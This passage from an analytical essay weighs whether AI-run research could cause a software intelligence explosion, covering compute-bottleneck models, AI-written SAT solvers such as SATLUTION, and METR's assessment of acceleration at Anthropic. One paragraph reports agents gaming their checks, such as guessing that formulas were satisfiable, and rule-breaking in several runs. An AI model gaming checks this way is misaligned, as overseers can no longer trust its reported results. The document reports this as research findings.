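Here L is research labour, K is the compute available for research, and Y is the pace of software progress, each as a multiple of its present level. The weight α (alpha) reflects the importance of compute, and the parameter ρ (rho) determines how easily labour can replace it. If ρ is above 0, labour and compute are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any lack of compute. If ρ is below 0, they are complements, and adding labour without compute eventually helps very little, just as a company with a hundred buses gains little from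 its ten-thousandth driver. If ρ is exactly 0, the formula becomes K^α L^(1−α). More labour then always helps, but each addition helps less than the one before.

Davidson considers the case where ρ is −0.2, α is 0.5 and compute stays at its present level. As labour grows without limit, L^(−0.2) approaches zero and Y approaches 0.5^(−5) = 32. So even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software improve only about 30 times as fast as now. The table shows how the pace approaches this ceiling, and how it changes with other values of ρ.

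| Research labour | Pace if ρ = −0.4 | Pace if ρ = −0.2 | Pace if ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 times | 2.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 5.6 times | 24 times | 1,000 times |
| Unlimited | 5.7 times | 32 times | No ceiling |

The ceiling also depends heavily on α, which Davidson treats as less important. With ρ at −0.2, an α of 0.3 raises the ceiling to about 410 and an α of 0.7 lowers it to about 6. A lower ceiling would still permit a much faster pace than today's, but the pace couldn't rise indefinitely, and it would slow again as improvements got harder to find.

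Davidson reports estimates of ρ for other parts of the economy that range from −1.2 to −0.15, which imply ceilings of about 2 to 100. Researchers at Epoch AI had used an estimate of −0.4 for US manufacturing to argue that compute would soon stop any acceleration. Davidson doubts that such figures apply to AI research, because they come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while AI could change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers rather than smarter or faster ones. In a survey Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be about six times as fast if a company's researchers were all as good as its best one instead of its median one.

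Estimates over longer periods also tend to put ρ closer to 0, perhaps because firms reorganise their work to suit the inputs they have. AIs doing research might think fast enough to reorganise theirs in days or weeks. Davidson thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0 for AI research, because lower values imply ceilings that seem implausibly low. He bases this on conversations with AI researchers and on thinking through what they could do with abundant labour, which is much weaker evidence than a measurement.

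Compute would not stay fixed either. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, which draws on an analysis from November 2026, compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. In the CES formula, the ceiling rises in proportion to compute, so it would also rise 2.6-fold. The computers that ran optimisation solvers became only about 16 percent faster each year. That figure describes the speed of a single machine rather than total capacity, but if hardware sets the pace of software, AI software should probably improve faster than solvers did.

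### Two answers from the same four companies

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated how well labour replaces compute in AI research itself. Its measure was the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

Whitfill and Wu also worked out when AI systems that do all the research on fixed hardware would produce explosive growth. If labour and compute are substitutes, r must exceed 1, which is the usual condition. If σ is exactly 1, r times labour's share of the inputs, 1 − α, must exceed 1, so with equal shares r must exceed 2. If labour and compute are complements, explosive growth requires improvements to get easier to find as software gets better. They consider this fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could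 then cause an explosion too.

Their data contain 27 yearly observations, covering DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. The method relies on how companies respond to prices. When compute becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to wages, a company that minimises its costs should raise its compute per employee by σ percent.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, when they used the raw amount of research compute. That would make labour and compute strong substitutes. When they instead used the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest training runs, they estimated σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make labour and experiments perfect complements.

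The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same behaviour. Suppose the price of compute halves relative to wages, while a company's largest training runs and its research compute per employee both grow eightfold. Compute per employee has doubled three times while the price halved once, so σ appears to be 3. But a full-sized experiment now needs eight times as much compute at half the price, so it costs four times as much relative to wages. The company still runs as many full-sized experiments per employee as before, so σ appears to be 0.

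The estimate for large experiments has a serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments the same every year, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the regression, so the model's very close fit to the data is not reassuring.

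The estimate for raw compute is less robust than it looks. It fell to 0.89, slightly on the side of complements, when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently. They also point out that adding training compute as a control completely changed the result, which should not have happened if this version of the model were correct.

The choice between the two versions depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Davidson argues that they don't. Over the past ten years, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer near-full-sized experiments. If such experiments were the bottleneck, software progress should have slowed. This argument is good if measurements of software progress over those years are reliable, but some of the measured progress may have come from the growth of the training runs.

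### Algorithms that work better at larger scale

Gundlach and colleagues (2025) investigated this possibility in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. Epoch AI reports that the transformer was about 6 times as efficient in training runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10^16 operations. A company that trains ever larger transformers therefore records a growing gain over the LSTM without discovering anything new.

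Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports that training became an estimated 21,400 times as efficient between 2017 and 2025 at the growing scale companies actually used. If training runs had stayed at 10^18 operations, the gain would have been only 155-fold. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months at the growing scale, and would have doubled about every 13 months at the fixed scale. Most of the 155-fold gain came from a single change, the switch to transformers.

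If the lower figure is the right measure of what research achieved, existing estimates of r for AI are too high. In the naive method, r is proportional to the logarithmic growth of efficiency, and on that scale a 155-fold gain is only about half as large as a 21,400-fold gain. Roughly halving Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 would put them between about 0.6 and 0.96, all below the threshold for acceleration. This correction is rough because Gundlach and colleagues studied language models, while the estimates of r also cover computer vision and reinforcement learning. Chan and colleagues also think the estimates are biased upward, and they expect r to be lower when compute is fixed or grows slowly.

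However, the 155-fold figure applies only if training runs never exceed 10^18 operations, which is tiny by current standards. At 10^23 operations, the same algorithms give an estimated gain of more than 20,000-fold. AI researchers with a large but fixed amount of compute could look for algorithms that only work well at that scale, and Forethought notes that there might be many. Past progress at smaller scales may therefore be a poor guide, and scale dependence could make a software-driven explosion seem either less or more likely.

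The measurements are also uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments of at most 10^18 operations and extrapolated to 10^23. Epoch AI suspects that better training data account for much of the progress that earlier studies credited to algorithms. It points to a recent year in which AI capabilities improved without much growth in training compute. Other evidence suggests that Gundlach and colleagues understated how much gains depend on scale. They counted mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text, as a fixed twofold gain. Two studies that Forethought cites found gains of 7-fold and 20-fold that keep growing with scale.

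### Dividing the work among millions of researchers

Even with plenty of compute, a project may not be able to use all its researchers at once. In Jones's equation, enough effort can produce any pace, even if λ is well below 1. Trammell considers this implausible. Adding thousands more of today's engineers to a robot factory could not double its productivity in ten minutes, because someone has to identify, build and test each change, and some changes depend on the results of earlier ones.

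Trammell therefore limits effective research effort in the model to the smaller of E, the effort available, and P, the most effort that current tools and methods can divide, coordinate and recombine. If λ is 0.5 and P is a hundred times today's effort, a hundredfold rise in effort makes progress ten times as fast, and any further rise has no effect until P increases.

What happens in the long run depends on how quickly P grows:

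- If P keeps up with research effort, the limit never matters and the usual threshold for acceleration applies.
- If P grows more slowly than effort but faster than the technology itself, progress still accelerates, but more slowly.
- If P grows only fast enough to support exponential progress, automation may raise the pace without making it accelerate indefinitely.

AI researchers might start with a much higher P than people. Copies of a model share the same knowledge without each needing years of training, and they can exchange code and experiment logs immediately. But they also share the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers may eventually be able to make AI teams more diverse than human ones.

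Nobody has measured how fast P grows. Trammell thinks that a lack of researchers was usually the tighter limit in the past. If so, we can learn very little about P from records of human research, and P could matter a great deal once researchers are plentiful. Trammell still expects automation to produce a technological explosion, but considers forecasts of its timing incomplete without an estimate of P.

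### How long each round of improvement takes

Experiments also have a minimum duration. Training a neural network takes many steps, and each step depends on the result of the one before. Extra compute lets researchers train more networks at the same time, but they need better technology, such as faster chips, to shorten each run. Chan and colleagues note that the longest training runs can take three months or more.

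Solver research has no comparable delay. Even with a time limit of 5,000 seconds per problem, developers with enough machines can test a change on hundreds of problems in less than an hour and a half. Long experiments therefore can't explain why solvers improved steadily, but they could still slow AI progress.

By the end of Chan and colleagues' 17-month example, AI software doubles in efficiency about every two weeks. If each new model still took three months to train and all improvements had to wait for the next model, each model would have to be about a hundred times as efficient as the last to keep up that pace. Progress could still be very fast, but it would come in large jumps.

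Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines how this delay affects growth. He calls the time needed to go once around the feedback loop the generation time. Many models of the loop leave it out and use a continuous equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

If p is 1, efficiency grows exponentially. If p is above 1, efficiency reaches infinity on a definite date. Ord doesn't think anyone in the field expects this to happen literally, because growth would hit physical limits first.

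Ord calls this exponent r, but here r means the returns to research effort, λ/β. Putting AI-run research into Jones's equation gives an exponent of p = 1 + λ − β, or equivalently 1 + β(r − 1), so p and r pass 1 at the same point but usually differ elsewhere. Stockfish's r of 0.825 corresponds to a p of 0.92. For Chan and colleagues' values, both are about 1.39, but only because β is close to 1. With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.36, r is still 1.39 but p is 1.14.

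### Faster than exponential, without an asymptote

The equation dA/dt = kA^p allows faster-than-exponential growth only if there is also an asymptote. Other equations don't have this restriction. Ord's example is

dA/dt = A log A

where log is the natural logarithm. The growth rate, (1/A)(dA/dt), is log A, so it keeps rising as A grows. The solution is A(t) = A₀^(e^t), where A₀ is the starting value. If A₀ is 2, A goes from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, squaring at regular intervals. An exponential only multiplies by the same factor in each interval, so A eventually overtakes every exponential.

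To check for an asymptote, Ord calculates how long A would take to grow from A₀ to infinity. If dA/dt = f(A), this time is the integral of 1/f(A) over that range. For f(A) = A², it is 1/A₀, so A becomes infinite after a finite time. For f(A) = A log A, the integral is log(log A), which grows without limit, so A never becomes infinite in a finite time. But log(log A) grows extremely slowly, so A starting from 2 passes 10^100 in less than six units of time.

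Few continuous equations produce growth that is faster than exponential but has no asymptote. Such growth is easy to get if improvement comes in separate rounds, as it does when companies train one model after another. With a fixed generation time, only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so there can be no asymptote, however large the improvements are. For instance, if each round adds A² to A, efficiency grows roughly as fast as in the A log A case.

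Ord proves that an asymptote requires generation times that shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total, and improvements that add up to an unlimited amount. Generation times that halve each round, as in Yudkowsky's thought experiment, shrink fast enough, because 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on would shrink too slowly, because their total grows without limit.

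In practice, generation times probably can't approach zero. Ord therefore expects that if AI takes over its own research, growth would first accelerate as generation times got shorter, then settle into a very fast exponential once they could get no shorter, and finally slow as the software approached its limits.

Such a limit could still permit a very fast pace. Suppose each round doubles efficiency, and the generation time falls from six months to one month and stays there. Efficiency would grow 4-fold a year at first and 4,096-fold a year once the generation time reached one month. Ord similarly argues that even a constant tenfold speed-up could be dangerous, because it would fit a decade of human-led progress into each year.

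### Ways around the limits

Companies might avoid the compute limit by designing experiments that use less compute. When AI software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments with models of a given capability. Neither labour nor experiments would then be fixed, so progress would accelerate if r were above 1, even if the two were complements. Davidson considers this a fundamental problem for the compute objection. But it applies only if experiments don't need to grow. Whitfill and Wu point out that if researchers must test ideas on models close to the largest ones, efficiency gains make both the experiments and the largest models bigger, and the number of experiments stays the same. A company could avoid this, at least for a while, by using its efficiency gains to train models of the same capability with less compute.

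Researchers can also use small experiments to predict what will work at full size. If tests at a thousandth of the full size are reliable, the same compute allows a thousand times as many tests. That is a one-off gain, however, so to keep up with a growing supply of labour, researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating. Chan and colleagues note that some extrapolations from very small models already work, but that small experiments may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales.

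A lot of past research did not need much compute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how many operations developers used to produce a set of innovations. Half would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model, or with only eight H100 chips. But requirements doubled each year among the innovations that used significant resources. Barnett's count also gives every innovation equal weight, while Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gains to just a few. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that even small models benefit from some techniques, such as layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range. It also reports that the benefits of other techniques appear only as compute grows.

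Taking all this into account, Davidson puts the probability of a software intelligence explosion at 10 to 40 percent, despite the compute limits. He defines it as at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute (physical compute multiplied by software efficiency) in under a year, without more hardware.

Long training runs may be avoidable too. More efficient training lets a company reach the same capability in less time. Developers can also improve an existing model with further training or better scaffolding, the software that gives the model tools and organises its work. Ord notes that an AI system could redesign its scaffolding in seconds, far faster than anyone could train a new model. But he expects such gains to run out quickly if the model itself doesn't change.

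## What has AI-run research done to solvers and other algorithms so far?

Several teams have used language models to improve SAT solvers, so we can test the counter-argument on the kind of software the record covers. The early systems rewrote a few rules inside a human-built solver. By 2026, AI agents (systems that plan, write code and run tests largely on their own) were writing whole solvers in under two hours.

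### Rewriting the rules inside a solver

A SAT solver uses many heuristics to decide things such as which variable to set next and when to abandon a search and restart. In *AutoSAT*, by Sun, Ye and colleagues, a language model rewrites the heuristics of a simple solver with a few hundred lines of code, and the system tests whether each new version is faster. Across 19 collections of problems, the improved solvers beat MiniSat, which is widely used in industry, on 12 and the leading solver Kissat on 4. The researchers also asked language models to write a complete solver, but the results were too simple to compete.

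Other teams started from stronger programs. *SolSearch* reports that changes made by a language model improved the score of Z3, a widely used solver, by 11 percent. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *A Self-Optimizing Framework for SAT Solvers via Population Evolution*, used three language models to modify the solver Kissat. One analysed strategies, one proposed new ones and one wrote the code. Their best solver, AE-Kissat-MAB, differed from an existing variant of Kissat mainly in one function.

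AE-Kissat-MAB won the main track of the 2025 SAT Competition. It solved 327 of the 400 problems, while the runner-up, Kissat-public, solved 321, according to *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025). Its lead came from satisfiable problems, of which it solved 173 and Kissat-public solved 163. It solved slightly fewer unsatisfiable ones. We can't tell how much of the lead came from the language models, because the two solvers also differed in other ways.

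### How SATLUTION rewrote whole solvers

In September 2025, researchers at the chip company NVIDIA went further with a system called SATLUTION, in which agents could change any part of a solver. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, gave the agents the code of five solvers from the 2024 competition. The agents then worked in rounds:

1. A planning model studied the code and earlier results and proposed changes, and a coding model made them.
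2. The system compiled the new solver and ran it on 115 easy formulas to catch crashes and obvious errors.
3. It ran the solver on harder problems with known answers. If the solver found a solution, the system checked it against the formula. If the solver reported that no solution existed, a separate program checked its proof.
4. If the solver passed, 800 computers ran it on the 400 problems from the 2024 competition, and the agents used the results to plan the next round.

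Over 70 rounds, 11 versions crashed on some problems, 4 gave wrong answers or invalid proofs, and 9 were much slower than before. The system discarded all of these.

Yu and colleagues then tested the best versions on the 2025 competition problems, which the agents had never seen. SATLUTION had not entered the competition, so the researchers also ran the top two competitors on their own computers for comparison.

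| Solver | Problems solved in the official competition | Problems solved in Yu and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Best SATLUTION version | Did not enter | 347 |
| AE-Kissat-MAB (winner) | 327 | 334 |
| Kissat-public (runner-up) | 321 | 331 |

Two other SATLUTION versions solved 345 and 344 problems. The competition ranks solvers by PAR-2, the average solving time with each unsolved problem counted as twice the time limit. The best three SATLUTION versions also had lower PAR-2 scores than the competitors. In the official competition, the winner scored 2,265 seconds and the runner-up 2,423.

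AE-Kissat-MAB, one of the 2025 winners that Yu and colleagues describe as human-designed, also used language models, as Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) point out in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*. So Kissat-public is probably the better benchmark for human work, and SATLUTION led it by 16 problems.

People did much of the work on SATLUTION. They chose the five starting solvers, built the checking and testing systems, and wrote the initial rules, which explained basic solver techniques and banned unsafe shortcuts. In an early trial of 20 rounds without those rules, 7 rounds failed and 8 produced much worse solvers. The agents also struggled without supervision. People stepped in when solvers crashed or gave wrong answers, and in later rounds people chose the overall strategy and left the agents to implement it. Yu and colleagues thought the agents could plan programming tasks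 well but didn't know enough about SAT to supply the ideas.

### How many years of human progress was it worth?

Solver records usually give yearly speed-ups, whereas SATLUTION's lead is measured in problems solved. The official scores allow a rough conversion. The winner's PAR-2 score implies that it spent about 176,000 seconds in total on the problems it solved. Suppose that each doubling of the time limit adds the same number of solved problems, so that the number solved within t seconds is a + b log t, where a and b are constants and log is the natural logarithm. The total time is then about b times the limit of 5,000 seconds, so b is about 35, which gives about 24 extra problems per doubling.

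By this conversion, solving 16 more problems than Kissat-public means being about 58 percent more efficient. SAT solvers have historically become 16 to 24 percent more efficient each year, so SATLUTION was two to three years of progress ahead of the runner-up, even though it started from the previous year's code. If Yu and colleagues picked the best versions by their results on the 2025 problems, the true lead is somewhat smaller.

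The work took weeks. If that means one or two months, the agents and their supervisors improved solvers at least ten times as fast as the field normally does. But this estimate excludes the time people spent preparing the system, and the agents had five good solvers to combine.

The whole project cost less than $20,000. The language models cost about $1,900, and Yu and colleagues valued the 90,000 hours of processor time at $9,000 to $13,500, so testing cost at least four times as much as the AI labour. This supports the argument that experiments become the main constraint once research labour is cheap, although here experiments were cheap enough to allow very fast progress.

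### Solvers written for one kind of problem

A solver designed for one kind of problem can be much faster than a general one, but writing one was rarely worth an expert's time. Green and colleagues tested whether AI agents change that. They took 189 families of SAT problems, where the problems in each family share an origin, and gave an agent 80 percent of the problems in each family. The agent had up to two hours of working time and ten test submissions to write a solver from scratch, without internet access. The final test used the remaining problems.

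For each family, Green and colleagues compared the agent's solver with the one that did best on that family among the last four competition winners. The agent's solver was better for 121 families. PAR-2 scores, including the time needed to check the answers, fell about fivefold on average. Each solver cost an average of $37 and took an hour and a half to produce.

At the historical pace, a fivefold gain would take seven to eleven years. But these solvers aren't general replacements for Kissat. Most don't attempt problems from other families, and many are faster because they identify the problem a formula encodes. One identifies formulas that encode the problem of placing rooks on a chessboard. If there are more rooks than the rows can hold, it immediately reports that no solution exists, while a general solver may have to search for a long time.

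The solvers also did less well in practical use. Green and colleagues built specialist solvers for five real systems, including tools that check circuits and programs, and tested them on new tasks. Only two beat the systems' existing solvers. Some of the existing solvers had advantages that the specialists lacked, such as the ability to reuse work from one formula to the next.

Akiba (2025) describes another way to speed up solving, which is to change the formula instead of the solver. Akiba works at Sakana AI and was on the team that won the 2025 ICFP Programming Contest, where the task was to map an unknown maze from ambiguous hints. The team translated the hints into a formula for a SAT solver, then used ShinkaEvolve, Sakana's system for improving code with language models, to find a better translation.

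After 320 trials, which cost about $60, solving time fell from 2.86 to 0.44 seconds for a maze with 18 rooms and from 127 to 13 seconds for one with 24. The most useful change added variables for which rooms are connected, so the solver could determine these connections before working out which doors make them. The team later used the same idea by hand on other problems.

Like AlphaEvolve, which Google introduced in 2025, ShinkaEvolve repeatedly changes a program, tests the new versions and builds on the better ones. AlphaEvolve works on a single file of up to a few hundred lines, according to Yu and colleagues, while SATLUTION works on hundreds of files. *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (2026) reports that ShinkaEvolve matched AlphaEvolve's result on a circle-packing problem with orders of magnitude fewer tests. Better search methods like ShinkaEvolve's reduce the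 compute needed for each improvement.

### The 2026 SAT Competition

The 2026 SAT Competition doesn't settle whether AI-written solvers are now better than human-written ones. It gave AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers their own awards in each track and made them ineligible for the regular prizes. Green and colleagues report that a general solver built from over a hundred of their early specialists won "the SAT track", but under these rules that was presumably an award for AI solvers.

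A team from Huawei and Huazhong University of Science and Technology won the AI award for satisfiable problems in the parallel track, according to a promotional article in Chinese, 机器之心's *LLM For Algorithm Design，华为联合团队斩获SAT 2026大赛AI赛道冠军* (2026). The article says AI-tuned solvers could win only if they beat the best solver made without AI. If so, the team's solver beat every conventional entry on those problems. However, the official rules include no such condition for that track and give the award to the best AI solver.

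Solvers competing for the regular prizes also improved. MallobSat's team added Satsuma, a tool that finds symmetries in a formula so that the solver doesn't have to search equivalent cases separately. SAtRes, the team's research group, reports that the new version solved 18 more problems than the runner-up in the parallel track, compared with three more in 2025. The problems change each year, so the two leads aren't strictly comparable, but human teams can achieve a lead as large as SATLUTION's.

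### Better theoretical bounds without faster solvers

In October 2026, AI systems also made a major advance in the theory of SAT. In 3-SAT, a standard version of the problem, each condition involves at most three variables. Trying every combination of values for n variables takes about 2^n steps. Much faster algorithms existed, but their exponents still grew in proportion to n. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that this would be true of any algorithm for 3-SAT.

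OpenAI announced on 26 October that its model had refuted the hypothesis. A day later, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presented an algorithm where the exponent in the running time grows more slowly than n. One of Anthropic's internal Claude models found the algorithm, and the company wrote the result in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Anthropic labelled the text as mostly AI-generated and said people understood only parts of it.

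Such a result describes what happens as problems become arbitrarily large, and may not apply to problems that anyone wants to solve. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the better of the two versions of OpenAI's algorithm does better than trying every combination only for formulas with at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store such a formula, so for practical purposes the algorithm is far slower than Kissat.

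This result brought no software progress by the measure used for solvers. It is still a large theoretical advance, and it shows that AI systems can find algorithms that people had not found. Researchers may eventually turn some of the ideas into faster code. Two companies' models refuted the same hypothesis within a day of each other, which also suggests that a lot of AI research effort could be duplicated.

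### A one-off gain or a faster pace?

SATLUTION's solvers improved quickly in the first five to ten of its 70 rounds, as the agents combined the strengths of the five starting programs. Later gains were smaller, and it took about 50 rounds to overtake the 2025 winner on the 2024 problems. This looks like a burst, which is what Jones's equation predicts when research effort suddenly rises and then stays level. AI systems would have to produce similar gains year after year to show a lasting increase in pace.

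The agents may also have been using up a stock of existing ideas. Green and colleagues found no new algorithms in their specialists' code. The agents had chosen suitable published methods and implemented them efficiently. Most of SATLUTION's changes likewise seem to adapt or combine known techniques, such as symmetry breaking and automatic switching between heuristics. If agents can only recombine what people have published, their progress will slow once they have tried the best combinations. But human developers also rely heavily on each other's ideas, so recombination can continue for a long time if new ideas keep arriving.

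There are two reasons to expect more than a single burst. One is that the agents' gains had not levelled off in Green and colleagues' experiment. An agent's first submission took 28 minutes and $11 on average and improved scores 1.7-fold. A full run cost $37 and improved them 4.4-fold, so about 3.4 times the spending brought almost three times as many doublings in score.

The AI systems doing the research are also improving. In Sun and colleagues' work, language models couldn't write a competitive solver from scratch. In 2025, SATLUTION's agents could rewrite whole solvers, but they needed human guidance. By 2026, Green and colleagues' agents could write specialised solvers without help during the run. This outside source of research effort could therefore keep growing.

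The results also fit the earlier explanation of why progress looks smooth. SATLUTION's average score improved through many small gains, much as it has for human developers, but progress on individual kinds of problem was much more abrupt. Not counting the time needed to check answers, PAR-2 scores fell more than a thousandfold for 32 of the 189 families when the specialists were used. On one family the score became about 10,000 times worse, because the test included a formula with shuffled variables that the agent had never seen.

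### Is SAT unusually easy for AI?

SAT is close to ideal for AI-run research because programs can quickly check whether an answer is right and measure how long it took. Agents can therefore try many changes without waiting for human judgement. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) finds that language models are particularly good at improving solvers when a system automatically compiles, checks and times the code. Automatic scoring has also helped in planning, where a program looks for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. In *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning* (2026), heuristics developed by language models matched or beat the best hand-made ones.

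Even with good checks, agents look for ways to score well without doing the task. Without the initial rules, SATLUTION's agents tried guessing that a formula had a solution instead of finding one. Yu and colleagues hid the PAR-2 scores from the agents until after round 33 so that the agents would improve the solver in general and not just that score. Green and colleagues found rule-breaking in seven runs, which they repeated. In fields where checking is harder, people could mistake such shortcuts for progress.

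Chess engines would be a harder test, because detecting small gains takes so many games. The Stockfish patch described earlier took 179,000 games to test, so testing a hundred patches like it would take around 18 million. AI agents could easily propose changes faster than volunteers' computers can test them. The number of computers would then limit the pace of progress, unless the agents proposed better changes than people do.

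SATLUTION depended on the SAT Competition's requirement that entrants publish their code. The best optimisation solvers are commercial, so outside researchers can't give agents the solvers' code to build on. The companies that own these solvers could do so, but they might not publish how the improvements came about.

Some AI research tasks resemble solver development, such as making a piece of code run faster. Others, such as long training runs, take much longer to score, and their results may be hard to judge. We therefore can't infer from the SATLUTION result how much faster AI research as a whole would become. But fast, objective scoring also helped people improve solvers, so the human record on solvers is less representative of AI research too.

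## Has AI progress sped up as AI took over its own research?

In 2025 and 2026, AI companies handed most of their programming and part of their research to AI systems. If that raised research effort enough to matter, AI models should have improved faster in those years than before.

### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures on AI-written code. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems wrote a few percent of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80 percent in May 2026. In an October 2026 securities filing, the company said its model Claude wrote over 90 percent in September.

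Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces a broader measure, the share of AI research and development that AI leads under human supervision. Claude led under 1 percent of this work in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. As Tadepalli explains, Anthropic divided the work into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and had its own models rate how far AI had automated it. The company published only the totals, so outsiders can't check which tasks Claude leads.

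Claude's research judgement also seems to have improved. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026.

Other companies give less precise accounts. OpenAI reports using AI assistance in nearly every part of the company, and Google reports using it in almost all work that involves code, technical design or research ideas. OpenAI also published a report on its own research acceleration in September 2026, but Chan and colleagues consider companies' disclosed figures incomplete and uneven. They add that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which take experienced people hours or days.

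### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside study of the effect on progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had the equivalent of two and a half people on it full time from August to October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

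METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the team was not unanimous.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes the method, which places models and benchmarks on the same scale so that researchers can compare an old model that took easy tests with a new one that took harder tests. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

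That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions, such as a different distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times. Anthropic's earlier models may have scored below their true ability, which would make the later gains look too large. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

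Adding the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and makes a lasting change in the rate of progress more plausible. With only the public models, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The newer internal models don't fit that explanation. METR dated models by when most Anthropic employees could use them, but did not test the unreleased ones itself.

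METR roughly guessed that AI help caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. By that estimate, if the pace doubled, it would have risen by only about 20 percent without AI. METR thought other factors had probably played a large role when the speed-up began in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

### What Anthropic redacted

Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it wanted to avoid revealing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

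METR published enough benchmark analysis for readers to see how sensitive the doubling is to its assumptions. But Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that Anthropic redacted the reasons for crediting most of the current speed-up to AI. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the full version. The 80 percent figure is therefore the informed opinion of people who saw the data, and nobody outside can check it.

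There is some reason to take that opinion seriously. Mowshowitz reports that METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, so they weren't simply confirming what they already believed. METR also pointed out that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

### Why 90 percent of the code doesn't mean ten times the pace

Having AI write 90 percent of a company's code would make research ten times as fast only if research consisted entirely of writing code, people still wrote the other 10 percent at their old speed, and the extra code was as useful as the old.

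Kwa, a METR researcher, applied the bottleneck argument to code. If coding takes half of researchers' time and every experiment still requires the work that fills the other half, instant coding would at most double the number of experiments. A participant in the discussion of Kwa's post added that faster coding lets a team test more ideas but doesn't make any given idea more likely to work.

The broader measure of AI-led work implies a similar limit. If the 26 percent of work that Claude led no longer took any staff time, and nothing else changed, staff could do about 35 percent more work. A larger gain would require AI to speed up the other 74 percent too.

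In informal Slack polls in October 2026, Anthropic's employees said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In an earlier review, METR (2026) had criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that people struggle to judge such gains accurately. After Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain in the spring, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* said the figure's meaning was unclear. *My picture of the present in AI*, written shortly before, put the speed-up in research engineering at only about 1.6 times.

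Even if 12 is right, it could be consistent with a doubling of the pace. Cotra explains why in three steps:

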